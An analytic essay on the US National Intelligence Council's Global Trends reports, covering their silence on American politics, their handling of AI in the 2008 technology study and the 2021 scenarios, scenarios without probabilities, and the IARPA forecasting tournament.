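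The team found one neutral way to approach the subject of the United States. At the start of the project, it reviewed the bipartisan assumptions US planners had relied on since 1945 and asked which of them the future might upset. Gregory Treverton, the chairman, called the list "stunningly long" and said many of the assumptions were half-buried. This approach answered the 2012 reviewers well and was not partisan, but a list of what both parties believe leaves out whatever an election might decide. Trump had campaigned against several of the shared beliefs, and he withdrew the United States from the Trans-Pacific Partnership within days of taking office.

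Two reviewers criticized the edition for what it left out. Shay Hershkovitz, a political scientist and former Israeli intelligence officer, argued in The Hill (*National Intelligence Council report presents many questions, few answers*) that the council had practically ignored Trump to avoid a "political landmine". He said it had treated the United States as one more actor to observe, even though American policy shapes the future more than anyone else's. He wanted the council to ask what the new president's foreign policy would be and to make concrete recommendations.

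The charge that the council ignored the United States is too strong, since the North American annex has a passage headed "Eyes on the United States". But that passage also shows what Hershkovitz meant. It describes allies looking for reassurance and adversaries testing their room for manoeuvre, but it does not examine what the new administration might do.

Tom Engelhardt was harsher in The Nation's *Delusions of the US Intelligence Apparatus*. He complained that the report's picture of the future left out 15 years of American wars and the hundreds of US military bases abroad. The only future base the report mentions is a Chinese one on an island in Fiji. The report does include a future American president, a fictional President Smith, who shares a Nobel Peace Prize with the president of China after a nuclear explosion in South Asia in 2028.

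Engelhardt overstated some of this. The report does cite the long engagements in Afghanistan and Iraq as a reason to doubt that Washington will go on leading. He also wrote that sudden breaks were "simply not in their playbook", but the council had scattered invented news stories about them through the text.

Engelhardt's best point concerns resilience, which the council thought would predict a country's success better than its wealth or its army. The report lists Chinese weaknesses, such as corruption and an economy too dependent on investment, and American strengths, such as decentralised government and an inclusive society. He summed up the lesson as "Don't be China, be us." The council's own criteria support his criticism. They include a government that earns its people's trust, manageable public debt and a cohesive society. Thirty-odd pages earlier, the report had described sagging trust,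 polarised politics and a strained budget in the United States. On those criteria the country should have received a mixed score, but the council kept its flattering assumption of 2008 even after the academic review.

### The 2021 edition

In 2021 the council moved back towards generality. In the foreword, the National Intelligence Council says it organised the report around forces chosen partly because they are "relatively universal in scope", and that it included less on near-term issues and crises. This method filters out the politics of any single country. The council discusses polarisation mostly as a condition of societies in general. The Upheaval, a newsletter, read the report as a warning that identity politics might tear the world apart. The report is dated March 2021, and the council released it on 8 April, three months after a crowd stormed the US Capitol.

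The choice weakened the scenarios. The National Intelligence Council's *Welcome to Global Trends 2040* describes one in which the United States and its allies lead a resurgence of open democracies. Surely one of the first questions about that future is whether American politics could produce a government that would do this, and keep it in place for long enough.

The foreword also describes the purpose of *Global Trends* as assessing the "strategic environment for the United States". On this view, the report is written for the United States and covers what surrounds it. Government analysts would naturally see their job this way, and this probably explains more of the silence about the United States than fear does.

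### Where the custom comes from

US law directs intelligence analysts' attention abroad. The National Security Act of 1947, which created the CIA, denied it police powers and "internal security functions" because Congress did not want a secret police. The law still defines foreign intelligence as information about foreign governments, organisations and persons and about international terrorism. In 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress loosened this a little by expanding the definition of national intelligence to include information gathered inside the United States that bears on national security. Strict limits on collecting information about Americans and their companies remain.

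Directive 203's ban on advocating a policy has a similar effect, and the 2021 foreword lists it among the fundamentals of the council's craft. An analyst can easily appear to break the rule by accident when the subject is American. A forecast that an American tax cut will disappoint voters would sound like the opposition's argument against it, even though the same forecast about a Mexican reform is ordinary analysis.

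The council has given advice more freely when it has not addressed a particular country. In 2017 it wrote that retraining programmes, perhaps with tax incentives or wage subsidies, would particularly benefit rich countries that adopt technology quickly. The United States is one of those countries, but the council did not name it in that sentence, and the advice seems to have drawn no objections.

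The scandals of the 1970s gave agencies a more painful reason for caution. Presidents Johnson and Nixon both wanted proof that foreigners were behind the protests against the Vietnam War. The CIA responded with Operation CHAOS and opened files on thousands of Americans. CIA analysts also wrote *Restless Youth*, a paper on student unrest around the world that included a section on students in the United States. When Richard Helms, the Director of Central Intelligence, sent it to Henry Kissinger in 1969, he warned that this section lay outside the agency's charter and would embarrass everyone concerned if people learned of it. The press exposed CHAOS in December 1974. A Senate committee under Frank Church then investigated the agencies, and presidents since 1976 have restricted intelligence work on Americans by executive order.

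*Restless Youth* is a closer precedent than CHAOS for a public report that draws on published polls. CHAOS was spying, which is very different from writing such a report. The offence in *Restless Youth* was analysing American politics for a president who hoped for a particular answer.

None of these laws, orders and directives forbids the council from discussing US politics in a public report. An agency might have its own unpublished rule, but the 2017 edition remarked on polarisation and the election campaign, which suggests that no such rule bound the council. The council's reticence is a custom, and its chairmen could have relaxed it further without asking Congress.

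### What the custom costs a forecast about technology

Suppose a new technology has a 60 percent chance of arriving within 15 years if the US government funds a large programme, and a 10 percent chance if it does not. If the government has a 50 percent chance of funding the programme, the technology's overall chance is (0.5 × 60) + (0.5 × 10) = 35 percent. If present policy includes no programme and analysts assume that policy will not change, they will report 10 percent, which is too low by a factor of three and a half even if they understand the science perfectly.

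The same omission does the most harm when a single country leads a technology. When many countries are working on it, another government may fund what one declines to. American companies have long been ahead in AI, so much of its pace depends on decisions by the US government, including how much public research it funds, which chips it lets companies export, how many foreign researchers it admits and how quickly it allows power stations to be built.

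A reasonable reply is that the main readers of *Global Trends* are US policymakers, and an adviser does not normally forecast the client's own decisions. Officials want to know what the world will be like so that they can then choose well.

This works for next year's budget but works badly over 20 years, a period with five presidential and ten congressional elections. The president who reads the report doesn't control the later elections, and never controls Congress, the courts or the companies. That president has almost as little power over American policy 12 years from now as over Chinese policy, and needs a forecast of one as much as the other.

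It is harder to say how much this mattered for early warning of AI. People outside government made several of the important decisions after 2012. Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014, and a group of investors and researchers founded OpenAI in San Francisco at the end of 2015. A chapter on parties and elections would not have helped readers anticipate either event. Readers might at least have known where to look if a chapter on American institutions had given companies as much attention as Congress, so the neglect of companies was probably the more serious gap.

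### The case for keeping quiet

The main defence of the custom is that an agency that judges domestic politics gives politicians a reason to control it. A political appointee can dismiss the council's members at will. If those members published forecasts about the effects of each party's programme, presidents would care more about which party they favoured. The damage would spread beyond the chapter on the United States, because analysts whom a president had picked for loyalty would also write the Estimates on Iran and North Korea.

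They would also lose readers. The council spends about two years on each edition without knowing who will win the coming election, and delivers it around election time. In January 2017 it was writing for a president-elect who was already publicly fighting with the agencies over Russian interference in the election. A chapter on the likely results of Trump's policies would have confirmed his suspicions, and he or his staff might well have dismissed the rest of the report.

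The critics can reply with a line from Robert Jervis, a scholar of international relations, that Hershkovitz quotes: "Intelligence is easier to keep pure when it is irrelevant." Reticence has not fully protected the agencies either. They were in trouble with Trump in 2017, and Tulsi Gabbard's office later accused the drafters of the unpublished 2025 edition of pursuing a political agenda. Nobody can say how much worse relations would have been without it.

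Intelligence analysts have no special knowledge of American politics, but this is a weaker defence because, by Treverton's account, secrets don't help much in seeing more than a year or two ahead on any subject. If a lack of secret knowledge disqualified the council from writing about the United States in 2035, it would also disqualify it from writing about Brazil.

Others can do part of the job. In 2012 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank that had helped with the project, published its own report on US strategy alongside *Global Trends*. At the launch, its president, Frederick Kempe, noted that the National Intelligence Council had no mandate to make policy, and offered to draw out the recommendations its report implied. One was that the United States needed to reform its domestic politics. This division of labour is sensible, but a think tank's report lacks the standing of an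 official one, and busy officials may read only the latter.

The council could also go further than it has without predicting elections or making the recommendations Hershkovitz wanted. In the example of the large programme, the politically dangerous number is the 50 percent chance that the government will pay for it. The other two, 60 and 10 percent, only describe what would follow from each decision. Analysts make the same kind of conditional judgment about foreign governments all the time, though some readers would still see these two numbers as lobbying for the programme. Officials could combine them with their own view of what Congress will do.

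## How the reports treat technology: the 2008 technology study and the 2021 scenarios

Forecasting what would follow from a government's decision also requires someone who understands the technology. For the 2008 edition of *Global Trends*, the National Intelligence Council paid SRI Consulting Business Intelligence, a consultancy in Menlo Park, California, for that expertise. The firm wrote the council's *Disruptive Civil Technologies* (2008), which is labelled a "conference report" on its cover and carries a notice that its views are not official US positions.

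### How 102 technologies became six

The council asked the firm to identify six technologies, either civilian or with both civilian and military uses, that could emerge by 2025 and be disruptive. A technology counted as disruptive if it could noticeably strengthen or weaken US national power, even for a short time. The firm considered the geopolitical, military, economic and cultural elements of that power, with "cultural" meaning social cohesion.

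Its analysts in California and in Croydon, England, worked in stages:

1. They reviewed what the firm already knew from two standing research programmes, one on early signals of change and one on how technologies reach the market.
2. They gathered ideas in a workshop and on a wiki, and grouped them into clusters.
3. They described each technology and the disruption it might cause.
4. They screened the candidates against criteria from the council.
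5. They chose six out of 102 and wrote a profile of each.

The six technologies were biogerontechnology (treatments that slow ageing), energy storage materials, biofuels and bio-based chemicals, clean coal, service robotics (robots for work outside factories) and the Internet of Things (everyday objects connected to a network). Half of them concern energy, which is unsurprising in a study published when oil cost more than $100 a barrel.

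The 2008 study did not profile AI. Its definition of "disruptive" cannot explain the omission, since a technology that affected all four elements of national power would easily meet it. AI may have been one of the 96 rejected candidates, but the contents page lists no section on them. The analysts may also have thought of AI only as an ingredient of other technologies.

### AI as a part for robots

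In the robotics profile, the National Intelligence Council's contractors thought truly intelligent robots were unlikely by 2025, "the key barrier being AI". They expected robotics to change geopolitics little unless there was "a massive advance in AI technologies".

They then built four scenarios from two uncertainties: how far the technology would advance, which depended mostly on AI, and whether governments and companies would keep funding it.

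| | Interest and funding weaken | Interest and funding hold up |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited technical progress** | "Niche Products": AI research moves too slowly, and robots stay in military and specialist work | "Quasi-Autonomy": simple home robots sell well without being very intelligent |
| **Large technical progress** | "Lost Patience": AI advances too late to help robot makers, and goes into cars and consumer electronics instead | "Autonomous World": robots take over skilled factory jobs and look after the elderly in Japan |

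The analysts considered some large consequences of the last of these: unemployment rises as robots replace skilled workers, automated factories in Japan and the United States slow the growth of Chinese manufacturing, and the region's economy may collapse. The council therefore already had a scenario in 2008, under its own name, in which progress in AI upset the world economy.

The profile's weakness is that it treats AI as important mainly when it is built into a machine. Its forecast about robots held up well, because intelligent household robots were still rare in 2025. But by then the most capable AI systems were programs that wrote text and computer code. "Lost Patience" comes closest to this outcome, with AI advancing while robots disappoint, but the analysts described that future as a letdown for the robot industry and did not consider what else the AI might do.

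The study also listed signs to watch for, as a proper warning should. One was "toy becomes tool", when a toy robot can do something useful at home, such as fetching an object. Another, at the end of the profile on the Internet of Things, was progress in "software that act on behalf of people", which is a fair description of today's AI agents. But the analysts set no threshold for it, and an official in 2008 would have had little reason to single it out from the other signs.

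### What reached the main report

All six technologies appeared in the main report that November, in a foldout table of nine possible "technology breakthroughs" by 2025. The other three were clean water, devices that make the body stronger, and drugs and implants that improve the mind. The council named a second consultancy, Toffler Associates, as a source alongside SRI. The council graded the breakthroughs as "probable", "possible" or "plausible". Of these words, only "probable" is in the vocabulary that Directive 203 now provides, and readers have to guess how far apart "possible" and "plausible" are.

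The foldout table kept each technology's drivers, its barriers and the reason it might matter. It dropped the signs to watch for and the scenarios in which the outcome depended on AI progress. AI remained in the table as a barrier to service robots. The table is in the chapter on shortages of energy, food and water, and the text refers to it in a passage on why new fuels take so long to spread.

Five of the study's six technologies, all but service robotics, also appear in one of the main report's four fictional scenarios, "A World Without the West". Its Russian narrator recalls that China and India were the first to adopt the next generation of the internet, clean water, energy storage, biogerontechnology, clean coal and biofuels. In the plot, the technologies are a source of conflict between states, as Western frustration at China and India's lead helps bring about trade barriers that push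 China towards Russia.

### Would the breakthroughs come in time?

In 2012 the council gave technology a more prominent place. It listed four "megatrends" that it considered close to certain and six "game-changers" whose outcome it considered open. New technologies were one of the six game-changers, along with the world economy, governance, conflict, regional instability and the role of the United States.

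The council attached a question to each game-changer. For technology, it asked whether breakthroughs would come in time to raise productivity and to relieve the strains of a growing population, rapid urbanisation and climate change. In this framing, technology is a remedy that either solves existing problems or fails to arrive in time. There is no obvious place for a breakthrough that arrives in time but causes more problems than it solves.

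Elsewhere in the 2012 edition, the council did warn that individuals and small groups would get hold of cyber and biological weapons. That warning was about what people might do with tools. The council did not ask how capable the tools might become, or what they might do without anyone intending it.

### The place of technology in the 2021 report

By 2021 technology had become one of the National Intelligence Council's four structural forces. *Global Trends 2040* (2021) devotes 12 pages to it, the same as to the environment and economics each, and two fewer than to demography. These page counts give no evidence that the council neglected technology.

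The report begins with structural forces, including technology, which the executive summary describes as "setting the parameters" of the future. It then examines how societies and states respond to those forces, and finally presents scenarios. Most of the uncertainty enters at the second stage, and the National Intelligence Council attributes this to "the variability of human choices". In this argument, technology helps to set the limits within which politics can vary.

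The National Intelligence Council chose the four forces in *Global Trends 2040* partly because it could project them with reasonable confidence. That criterion suits demography, since everybody who will be 20 or older in 2040 had been born by the end of 2020 and could be counted. It is a poor criterion for AI, and *Global Trends 2040* more or less admits this in its technology chapter, which says that timelines "remain uncertain" and that technology advances "in unpredictable ways".

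They could be both confident and uncertain about technology because they mostly projected the spread of a familiar kind of AI. The section is called "Artificial Intelligence Becoming Mainstream". They expected that by 2040 AI would improve health care, transport, education and crop yields, transform almost all industries, help governments watch their citizens and make weapons more effective. These are large claims, and several already look cautious. But they are much more about how widely people will use AI than about how far its abilities might grow.

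One graphic does deal with what AI can do, on a timeline that extends to 2060. It starts with examples of "narrow" AI, which performs one task, from antilock brakes and spam filters to autonomous vehicles. Beyond them is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match or exceed human understanding and learning. A note beside AGI says that its "emergence and capability are unclear". That was reasonable in 2021, but the uncertainty was also a good reason to ask what would follow if AGI came early or did not come at all.

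The chapter's last paragraph covers existential risks, which could damage life on a global scale. It lists "runaway AI" alongside engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. The council calls these risks "anthropomorphic", presumably meaning man-made. It adds that such events are hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for, but that identifying them in advance can provide some resilience. A scenario would have been one way to do that, but none of the five scenarios includes runaway AI.

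### Three questions and five futures

Scenario writers usually begin with a few uncertainties and give each one different answers. Whatever they leave out of the questions tends to stay the same across the set, or to follow from the answers. The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* started from three:

1. How severe are the looming global challenges?
2. How do states and nonstate actors engage in the world, including the focus and type of their engagement?
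3. What do states prioritise for the future?

Two possible answers to each question would give eight combinations. The council wrote five scenarios, and gave no odds for any of them.

| Scenario | The world in 2040 | How it came about | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance of Democracies | The United States and its allies lead a revival of open democracy | Shared research after the pandemic brings an economic boom, while repression stifles innovation in China and Russia | One of several technologies that democracies develop and lead |
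| A World Adrift | Major powers ignore international rules, and China dominates Asia without leading the world | Debt, ageing and political deadlock weaken the West | Not named; technology "fails to provide solutions" |
| Competitive Coexistence | The United States and China trade heavily and compete for influence and technological dominance | Both want growth after a long trade war | Not named |
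| Separate Silos | Self-sufficient blocs form around the largest powers | Job losses, trade disputes and threats to health and security lead states to put up barriers | Helps some states to adapt and makes the blocs economically viable |
| Tragedy and Mobilization | The EU and China lead a global effort on the environment and poverty | A famine in the early 2030s sets off a worldwide youth movement | Not named |

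None of the questions is directly about how capable AI becomes, but the first leaves room for it. In the introduction, the National Intelligence Council counts disruption from technology among the shared global challenges, along with climate change, disease and financial crises, so an AI shock could have entered the scenarios as a severe challenge. The council instead devoted its two scenarios of radical change to a famine and the collapse of globalisation.

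The third question also covers AI, as something states can spend money on, and AI plays this role in Renaissance of Democracies. In that scenario, governments, companies and research institutes in rich democracies coordinate their work on AI, biotechnology and other fields, and over the next ten years they produce "a series of groundbreaking advances". The resulting boom transforms the world economy and leaves China and Russia behind. Of the five scenarios, this one most resembles a future with transformative AI, but AI is only one of several technologies behind the boom, and the advances result from good policy. In none of the five does a sudden gain in AI's abilities force governments to respond.

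This matters more because the council's introduction suggests that AI could not be added to the scenarios afterwards without disturbing them. It says that countries able to harness AI's productivity gains could deliver more services, reduce their debts and pay some of the costs of an ageing population. AI might also help some emerging economies avoid the "middle-income trap", in which growth stalls before a country becomes rich. Yet A World Adrift begins with Western governments struggling under debt and the costs of ageing, and in Renaissance of Democracies China is stuck in the middle-income trap by 2029. If very capable AI were widely available by the late 2020s, it would weaken the premises of both scenarios.

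Competitive Coexistence has a similar problem. In this scenario, employers move work from China to India, Southeast Asia and parts of Africa as Chinese wages rise, and incomes in those places go up. That depends on employers still needing large numbers of cheap workers in 2040. If AI and robots could do most of the work, a company leaving China might have little reason to hire in India.

Adding a fourth question with two possible answers would have doubled the combinations from eight to 16, and few officials will read more than a handful of stories about 2040. But the council could have replaced the second or third question, since both concern what states choose to focus on. It could also have kept all three questions and rewritten one of the two radical scenarios. A survey published in 2026 shows that making AI capability an axis is practical.

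### Why politics came first

The readers are one likely cause, since officials drafting a national security strategy work with alliances, sanctions, trade agreements and armed forces. The 2008 study was written for the same readers, and it judged technologies by their effect on US power. The evidence about who the readers are is solid. Their work explains why the council tends to describe AI as a contest between countries, but it does not fully explain why the question is missing, because people who write security strategies have good reason to care how powerful a rival's AI might become.

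There is less evidence for another suggestion, that the council organises its analysts by region, so that each considers technology in terms of a country or continent. National Intelligence Officers cover subjects as well as regions, and the 2008 study directed readers' questions to the officer for science and technology. How the council divided the work on the 2021 edition is not public.

The list of outside contributors is better evidence. The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* thanks John Ikenberry, a Princeton scholar of international relations, in its acknowledgements for helping to lead workshops on "key questions" and for three years of support. It names 38 other scholars in the same paragraph, most of them also specialists in international relations, and a separate team of 17 regional experts. If asked what is most uncertain about 2040, people like these will mostly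 name uncertainties about states. This is probably the most persuasive explanation, although nobody outside the project knows who proposed the three questions.

The council had access to people who knew about AI. Jason Matheny, who had run the intelligence agencies' research-funding body and founded a centre on emerging technology at Georgetown University, gave comments or other help on early drafts and outlines. James Manyika, who had studied the effects of automation on jobs at the consultancy McKinsey, and DJ Patil, a former chief data scientist of the US government, were among those who wrote papers, ran workshops or gave presentations. Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation for why AI did not become one of the three questions.

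The council bought technology expertise from contractors in 2008. In 2021 it commissioned work from Strategic Business Insights, the later name of the firm that wrote the 2008 study, but also from the Brookings Institution, the Council on Foreign Relations and RAND. Since the council was buying geopolitical expertise as well, the use of contractors alone cannot explain why geopolitics took precedence over technology.

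Contracting may also have done less direct harm by separating the people who studied technology from the people who designed the scenarios. The project page for *Global Trends 2025* dates "Global Scenarios to 2025" to February 2008, two months before the technology study, so at least some of the thinking about scenarios was finished before the technologists delivered their work. The two efforts may have overlapped, and the narrator's list in "A World Without the West" shows that the technology study later had some influence. Still, a firm paid to name six technologies has little chance to tell its client that the scenarios need a different axis.

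The last explanation is that AI's abilities improve in jumps, which analysts who work from trends cannot project. One example is the ImageNet contest, in which programs identified the objects in photographs. The winner's error rate was about 28 percent in 2010 and 26 percent in 2011. An analyst extending that trend would have expected 23 or 24 percent in 2012, but the actual figure was about 16 percent, because a team at the University of Toronto had entered a large neural network, the kind of program on which modern AI depends. The council published its 2012 edition a couple of months later, in December.

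The council says it prefers forces it can project, which directly supports this explanation. But this only explains why AI's abilities are missing from the projections. Scenarios are meant to explore what analysts cannot project, and the council's scenarios include a global famine in the early 2030s, which it could not have projected either.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that wants the United States to win the technological competition with China, makes a broader complaint. Its *Memorandum for President Trump on the Intelligence Community* argues that most collection and analysis still goes to traditional security threats and too little to economic competitiveness. SCSP is lobbying for a cause, so its account of this balance should be discounted somewhat. It wants the council to produce "net assessments", which compare the strengths of rivals, on important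 technologies. This remedy is also geopolitical, since a net assessment of AI would tell the president whether America or China was ahead but might not cover what AI would soon be able to do.

### Does technology matter only through politics?

The council's approach has a serious argument in its favor. An invention doesn't change the balance of power until someone funds it, permits it and uses it. Nuclear physics is the same everywhere, but some countries built bombs, others chose not to, and South Africa built several and then dismantled them. A forecaster in 1945 would have needed to understand governments as well as physics to foresee this.

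Politics also affects how fast technology spreads. The main report of 2008 cited research showing that a new production technology in the energy sector takes an average of 25 years to become widely adopted, largely because it needs new infrastructure. That delay gives states time to adjust, so an analyst who watches states will be roughly right. Officials can also influence many of the political decisions on which AI depends, which is a good reason to focus on those decisions in a report for officials.

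The argument weakens as the delay shortens. In 2021 the National Intelligence Council observed that the time needed to develop and deploy a technology was falling "from decades to years and sometimes faster". New software can reach people who already own a computer or a phone without the pipelines or filling stations that a new fuel needs. If a technology spreads within two or three years, governments may still be arguing about it when its main effects arrive.

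Treating technology as background also fails where the political forecast depends on a technological one. The National Intelligence Council judged that nuclear arsenals would continue to deter war "absent major technological change". The caveat is honest but leaves a great deal unexamined. If AI became good enough at sifting sensor data to find submarines that now hide successfully, a country that relied on them to retaliate after a nuclear attack could no longer be sure of doing so, and the politics of deterrence would change.

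The most serious failure comes if AI changes who holds power. The council noticed that large technology companies already had more resources, reach and influence than some states. Its second question covers nonstate actors, which include these companies, but its third is only about what states prioritise. If one company had AI that could do most scientific research, its directors' priorities might matter more than those of most governments. A government could try to take control of the company, but whether it succeeded would be one of the main uncertainties of the period.

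Power could also shift within states. Rulers have usually needed large numbers of people to work, pay taxes and fight, which gives even unpopular governments some reason to keep their citizens content. A government whose AI did most of the work and much of the fighting would need them less. Yet in the five scenarios, protests, elections and popular movements are as powerful as they are today, and in "Tragedy and Mobilization" they remake the international order.

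Finally, AI might come to hold power that people hold now. The council expected some militaries to delegate or automate certain decisions, and it named runaway AI as a danger to life on a global scale. Asking what states will prioritise in 2040 assumes that people will still be making states' decisions. That assumption was reasonable for most of the council's five scenarios, but at least one could have tested it.

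## Scenarios without probabilities and the forecasting tournament of 2011 to 2015

Directive 203 gives analysts words for stating odds in ordinary assessments, but they don't use them when they write scenarios for *Global Trends*. In its 2021 report, the National Intelligence Council called its five futures for 2040 "plausible, distinctive, and illustrative", and none of those words corresponds to a percentage. If the report had included a scenario about very capable AI, readers would still not have known how likely the council thought it was.

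The omission is odd because the council opened the same report with a quotation from Sherman Kent, who spent years trying to get intelligence analysts to state odds.

### What "serious possibility" meant

In March 1951 the agencies issued an Estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia, which had broken with Moscow, "a serious possibility" that year. A few days later, as Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, whose staff had taken it to mean much lower odds.

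Kent then put the question to his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had all approved the wording. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. They had agreed on a phrase without noticing that they disagreed about how likely war was.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table to prevent this. Their first version had 11 phrases, but they decided the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. The second had five, from "almost certain" (about 93 percent) to "almost certainly not" (about 7 percent), each with a margin on either side.

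They kept the word "possible" out of the table. Analysts were to use it for important developments whose likelihood nobody could estimate, so that readers would know to make contingency plans. Kent added that the word would stop serving this purpose if analysts also used it for trivial matters. This is probably the best precedent in American intelligence for scenarios without probabilities, but it covers only cases where the analyst has no basis for estimating any.

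Kent's opponents, whom he called the "poets", thought writing about human affairs could convey only a general sense of likelihood, and one of them accused him of giving language a bogus precision. Kent admitted that many readers were poets too and would miss an exact meaning however carefully an analyst expressed it. The editors who later reprinted his essay noted that his efforts to quantify judgments "did not prevail". Directive 203 has since partly adopted his approach, at least on paper.

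Vague words can do harm. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) retells the story of the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the plan had about a 30 percent chance of success, but told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy allegedly took the phrase to mean something better.

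### Why scenario writers leave out the odds

*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) traces scenario planning to the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that the US Air Force set up after the Second World War. RAND's analysts first tried to calculate a strategy for nuclear war, although nobody had any data on one. One early model recommended sending a fleet of ageing bombers without bombs to overwhelm Soviet air defences, because it ignored the pilots' lives and much else. Herman Kahn, a RAND physicist, turned to imagined histories instead. He thought they could give planners "ersatz experience" of nuclear war.

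Later planners made the method more orderly. A common version uses a two-by-two grid with a future in each box, as in the 2008 study of robots. The planners then work backwards from each future to what could have led to it. Planners who use this method hold that there are too many possible futures for anyone to calculate the odds of any one of them, and that a scenario succeeds if it changes how planners think.

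Odds can also narrow a reader's attention. If a report gave five futures chances of 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent, many busy officials would read about the first and plan for that. Intelligence agencies have good reason to worry about this. In 1983 a panel set up by the CIA's director reviewed the judgments made before major surprises. It traced the most serious errors to forecasts of a single outcome based on the prevailing wisdom of the time, as Bobby W. (2019), an intelligence analyst, recounts in *The Limits of Prediction*.

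Another worry is false precision. A figure of 15 percent for a scenario 20 years away may be only the average of several people's intuitions, but it looks like a measurement, and an official may give it more weight than they would.

Each detail added to a scenario makes the whole scenario less likely. Suppose a scenario depends on five developments, each with a 70 percent chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 percent. With ten such developments, it is less than 3 percent. A council that published "3 percent" beside a scenario would invite readers to skip it, even if a future broadly like it were quite likely.

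These are good arguments against putting a percentage on a whole story, but weaker arguments for leaving out odds altogether. An analyst can attach the odds to a broad development, such as AI doing most office work by 2040, and use the story only to illustrate it. The analyst can also give a range, such as "5 to 20 percent", to avoid implying much precision. For an official who might ignore a 5 percent chance of disaster, the analyst can state in the next sentence how much damage the disaster would do.

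When scenarios come without probabilities, readers supply their own instead of treating all the futures as equally likely, and a vivid story can distort those estimates. Scoblic and Tetlock give the example of people who think a war with China that starts with a clash in the Taiwan Strait is more likely than a war with China from any cause. The first cannot be more likely, because the second includes it.

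The agencies' own traditions favor stating some odds. In 1969 a CIA review of past Estimates recommended that a paper on a complicated subject present a few alternative futures, usually with a judgment of their relative likelihood. Fifty years later Bobby W. warned that a "laundry list" of scenarios without relative probabilities or signposts would only confuse policymakers more.

The council still touched on likelihood in the 2012 edition of *Global Trends*, where it called one of its four scenarios the "most plausible" worst case and another the "most plausible" best case. In the worst case, "Stalled Engines", the United States turns inward and globalisation stalls. In the best, "Fusion", the United States and China cooperate widely. The labels compare each scenario only with other bad futures or other good ones, so an official could not tell whether the council thought Stalled Engines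 was more likely than Fusion, or how likely it thought either was.

### The tournament

While the council was preparing that edition, another part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence was testing how well people could estimate the probability of world events. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams competed to produce the most accurate probabilities. The best known was the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran from the University of Pennsylvania.

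IARPA chose the questions, so no team could pick easy ones. One question was whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between 9 January and 1 April 2012, and another was whether the ratings agency Moody's would downgrade Greece's debt between 3 October and 30 November 2011. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe the first two years in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. Their project started with 2,246 participants in the first year and 1,648 in the second. The two years had 199 questions in total. Over all four years, thousands of volunteers made more than a million forecasts on over 500 questions.

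The volunteers were not typical members of the public. All had at least a bachelor's degree, 83 percent were men, and they had to take about two hours of tests before entering. They received a small flat payment regardless of their accuracy.

The organisers measured accuracy with the Brier score. For each possible outcome, they took the difference between the forecast and the result, counting 1 for what happened and 0 for what did not, then squared the differences and added them up. If a forecaster gives an event a 75 percent chance and it happens, the score is

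(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125.

A forecaster who gives an event a 75 percent chance scores 1.125 if it does not happen. Zero is perfect, 2 is the worst possible score, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. Because the score squares each error, forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 75 percent chance can expect to score 0.375 by saying so, but 0.5 by claiming to be certain it will happen.

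*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) followed 743 people who forecast in both years. Their average score was 0.30, much better than the 0.53 for someone who divided the chances evenly among the possible answers. This was still far from foresight, since a forecaster would score 0.30 on a yes-or-no question by giving the right answer a 61 percent chance.

Luck did not explain the differences between forecasters. The researchers identified the 100 best and 100 worst after the first 25 questions had closed, and the gap between the two groups lasted for the rest of the two years. The project also put the top 2 percent of forecasters from the first year into elite teams of 12 and called them superforecasters. Their scores did not fall back towards the average in the second year, as they would have if they had merely been lucky.

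Because the project assigned volunteers to conditions at random, researchers could also identify what made people more accurate. Working in teams helped, as did a course in probability that taught people to start from how often similar events had happened and to watch for overconfidence. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that this training took less than an hour and improved scores by 6 to 11 percent across the four years.

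In the first year, the project instead trained some volunteers in scenarios, teaching them to imagine more futures, use decision trees and avoid predicting too much change. They forecast better than people with no training, though not as well as those trained in probability. This is evidence for scenario planners' view that imagination is useful. But the training also warned against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent. The volunteers then had to state odds and were scored on them, unlike the people who write or read *Global Trends*.

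Researchers also used the tournament to test the complaint about false precision. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) rounded 888,328 forecasts into a few broad categories, including ones like those the agencies use. The rounding made the forecasts less accurate, which shows that the finer distinctions carried information. Superforecasters' forecasts lost accuracy even when rounded to the nearest 10 percent. Kent's opponents were therefore wrong to call numerical precision bogus, at least on questions that close within about a year.

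### Volunteers and professionals

The evidence from the tournament is narrower than the common summary that amateurs beat the CIA. It is also narrower than Scoblic and Tetlock's claim that Tetlock's top performers scored 30 percent better than career CIA analysts with access to classified information.

The Good Judgment Project was compared with a prediction market inside the intelligence community, where employees used points to buy and sell shares in possible events and the price served as a shared forecast. In *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, AI Impacts quotes Tetlock as putting the project's lead over this market at 25 or 30 percent. Oliver objected in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that the study behind such claims covered 139 questions and was not about superforecasters. The study used forecasts from the project's much larger pool of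 volunteers.

Part of the lead may therefore have come from how the project combined forecasts. Its formula gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then usually pushed the result closer to 0 or 100 percent. It did this because if several people with different information each say 70 percent, their combined information may justify a higher figure. The agencies could use such a formula on their own analysts' forecasts, which makes this finding more useful to them than the claim that outsiders are better.

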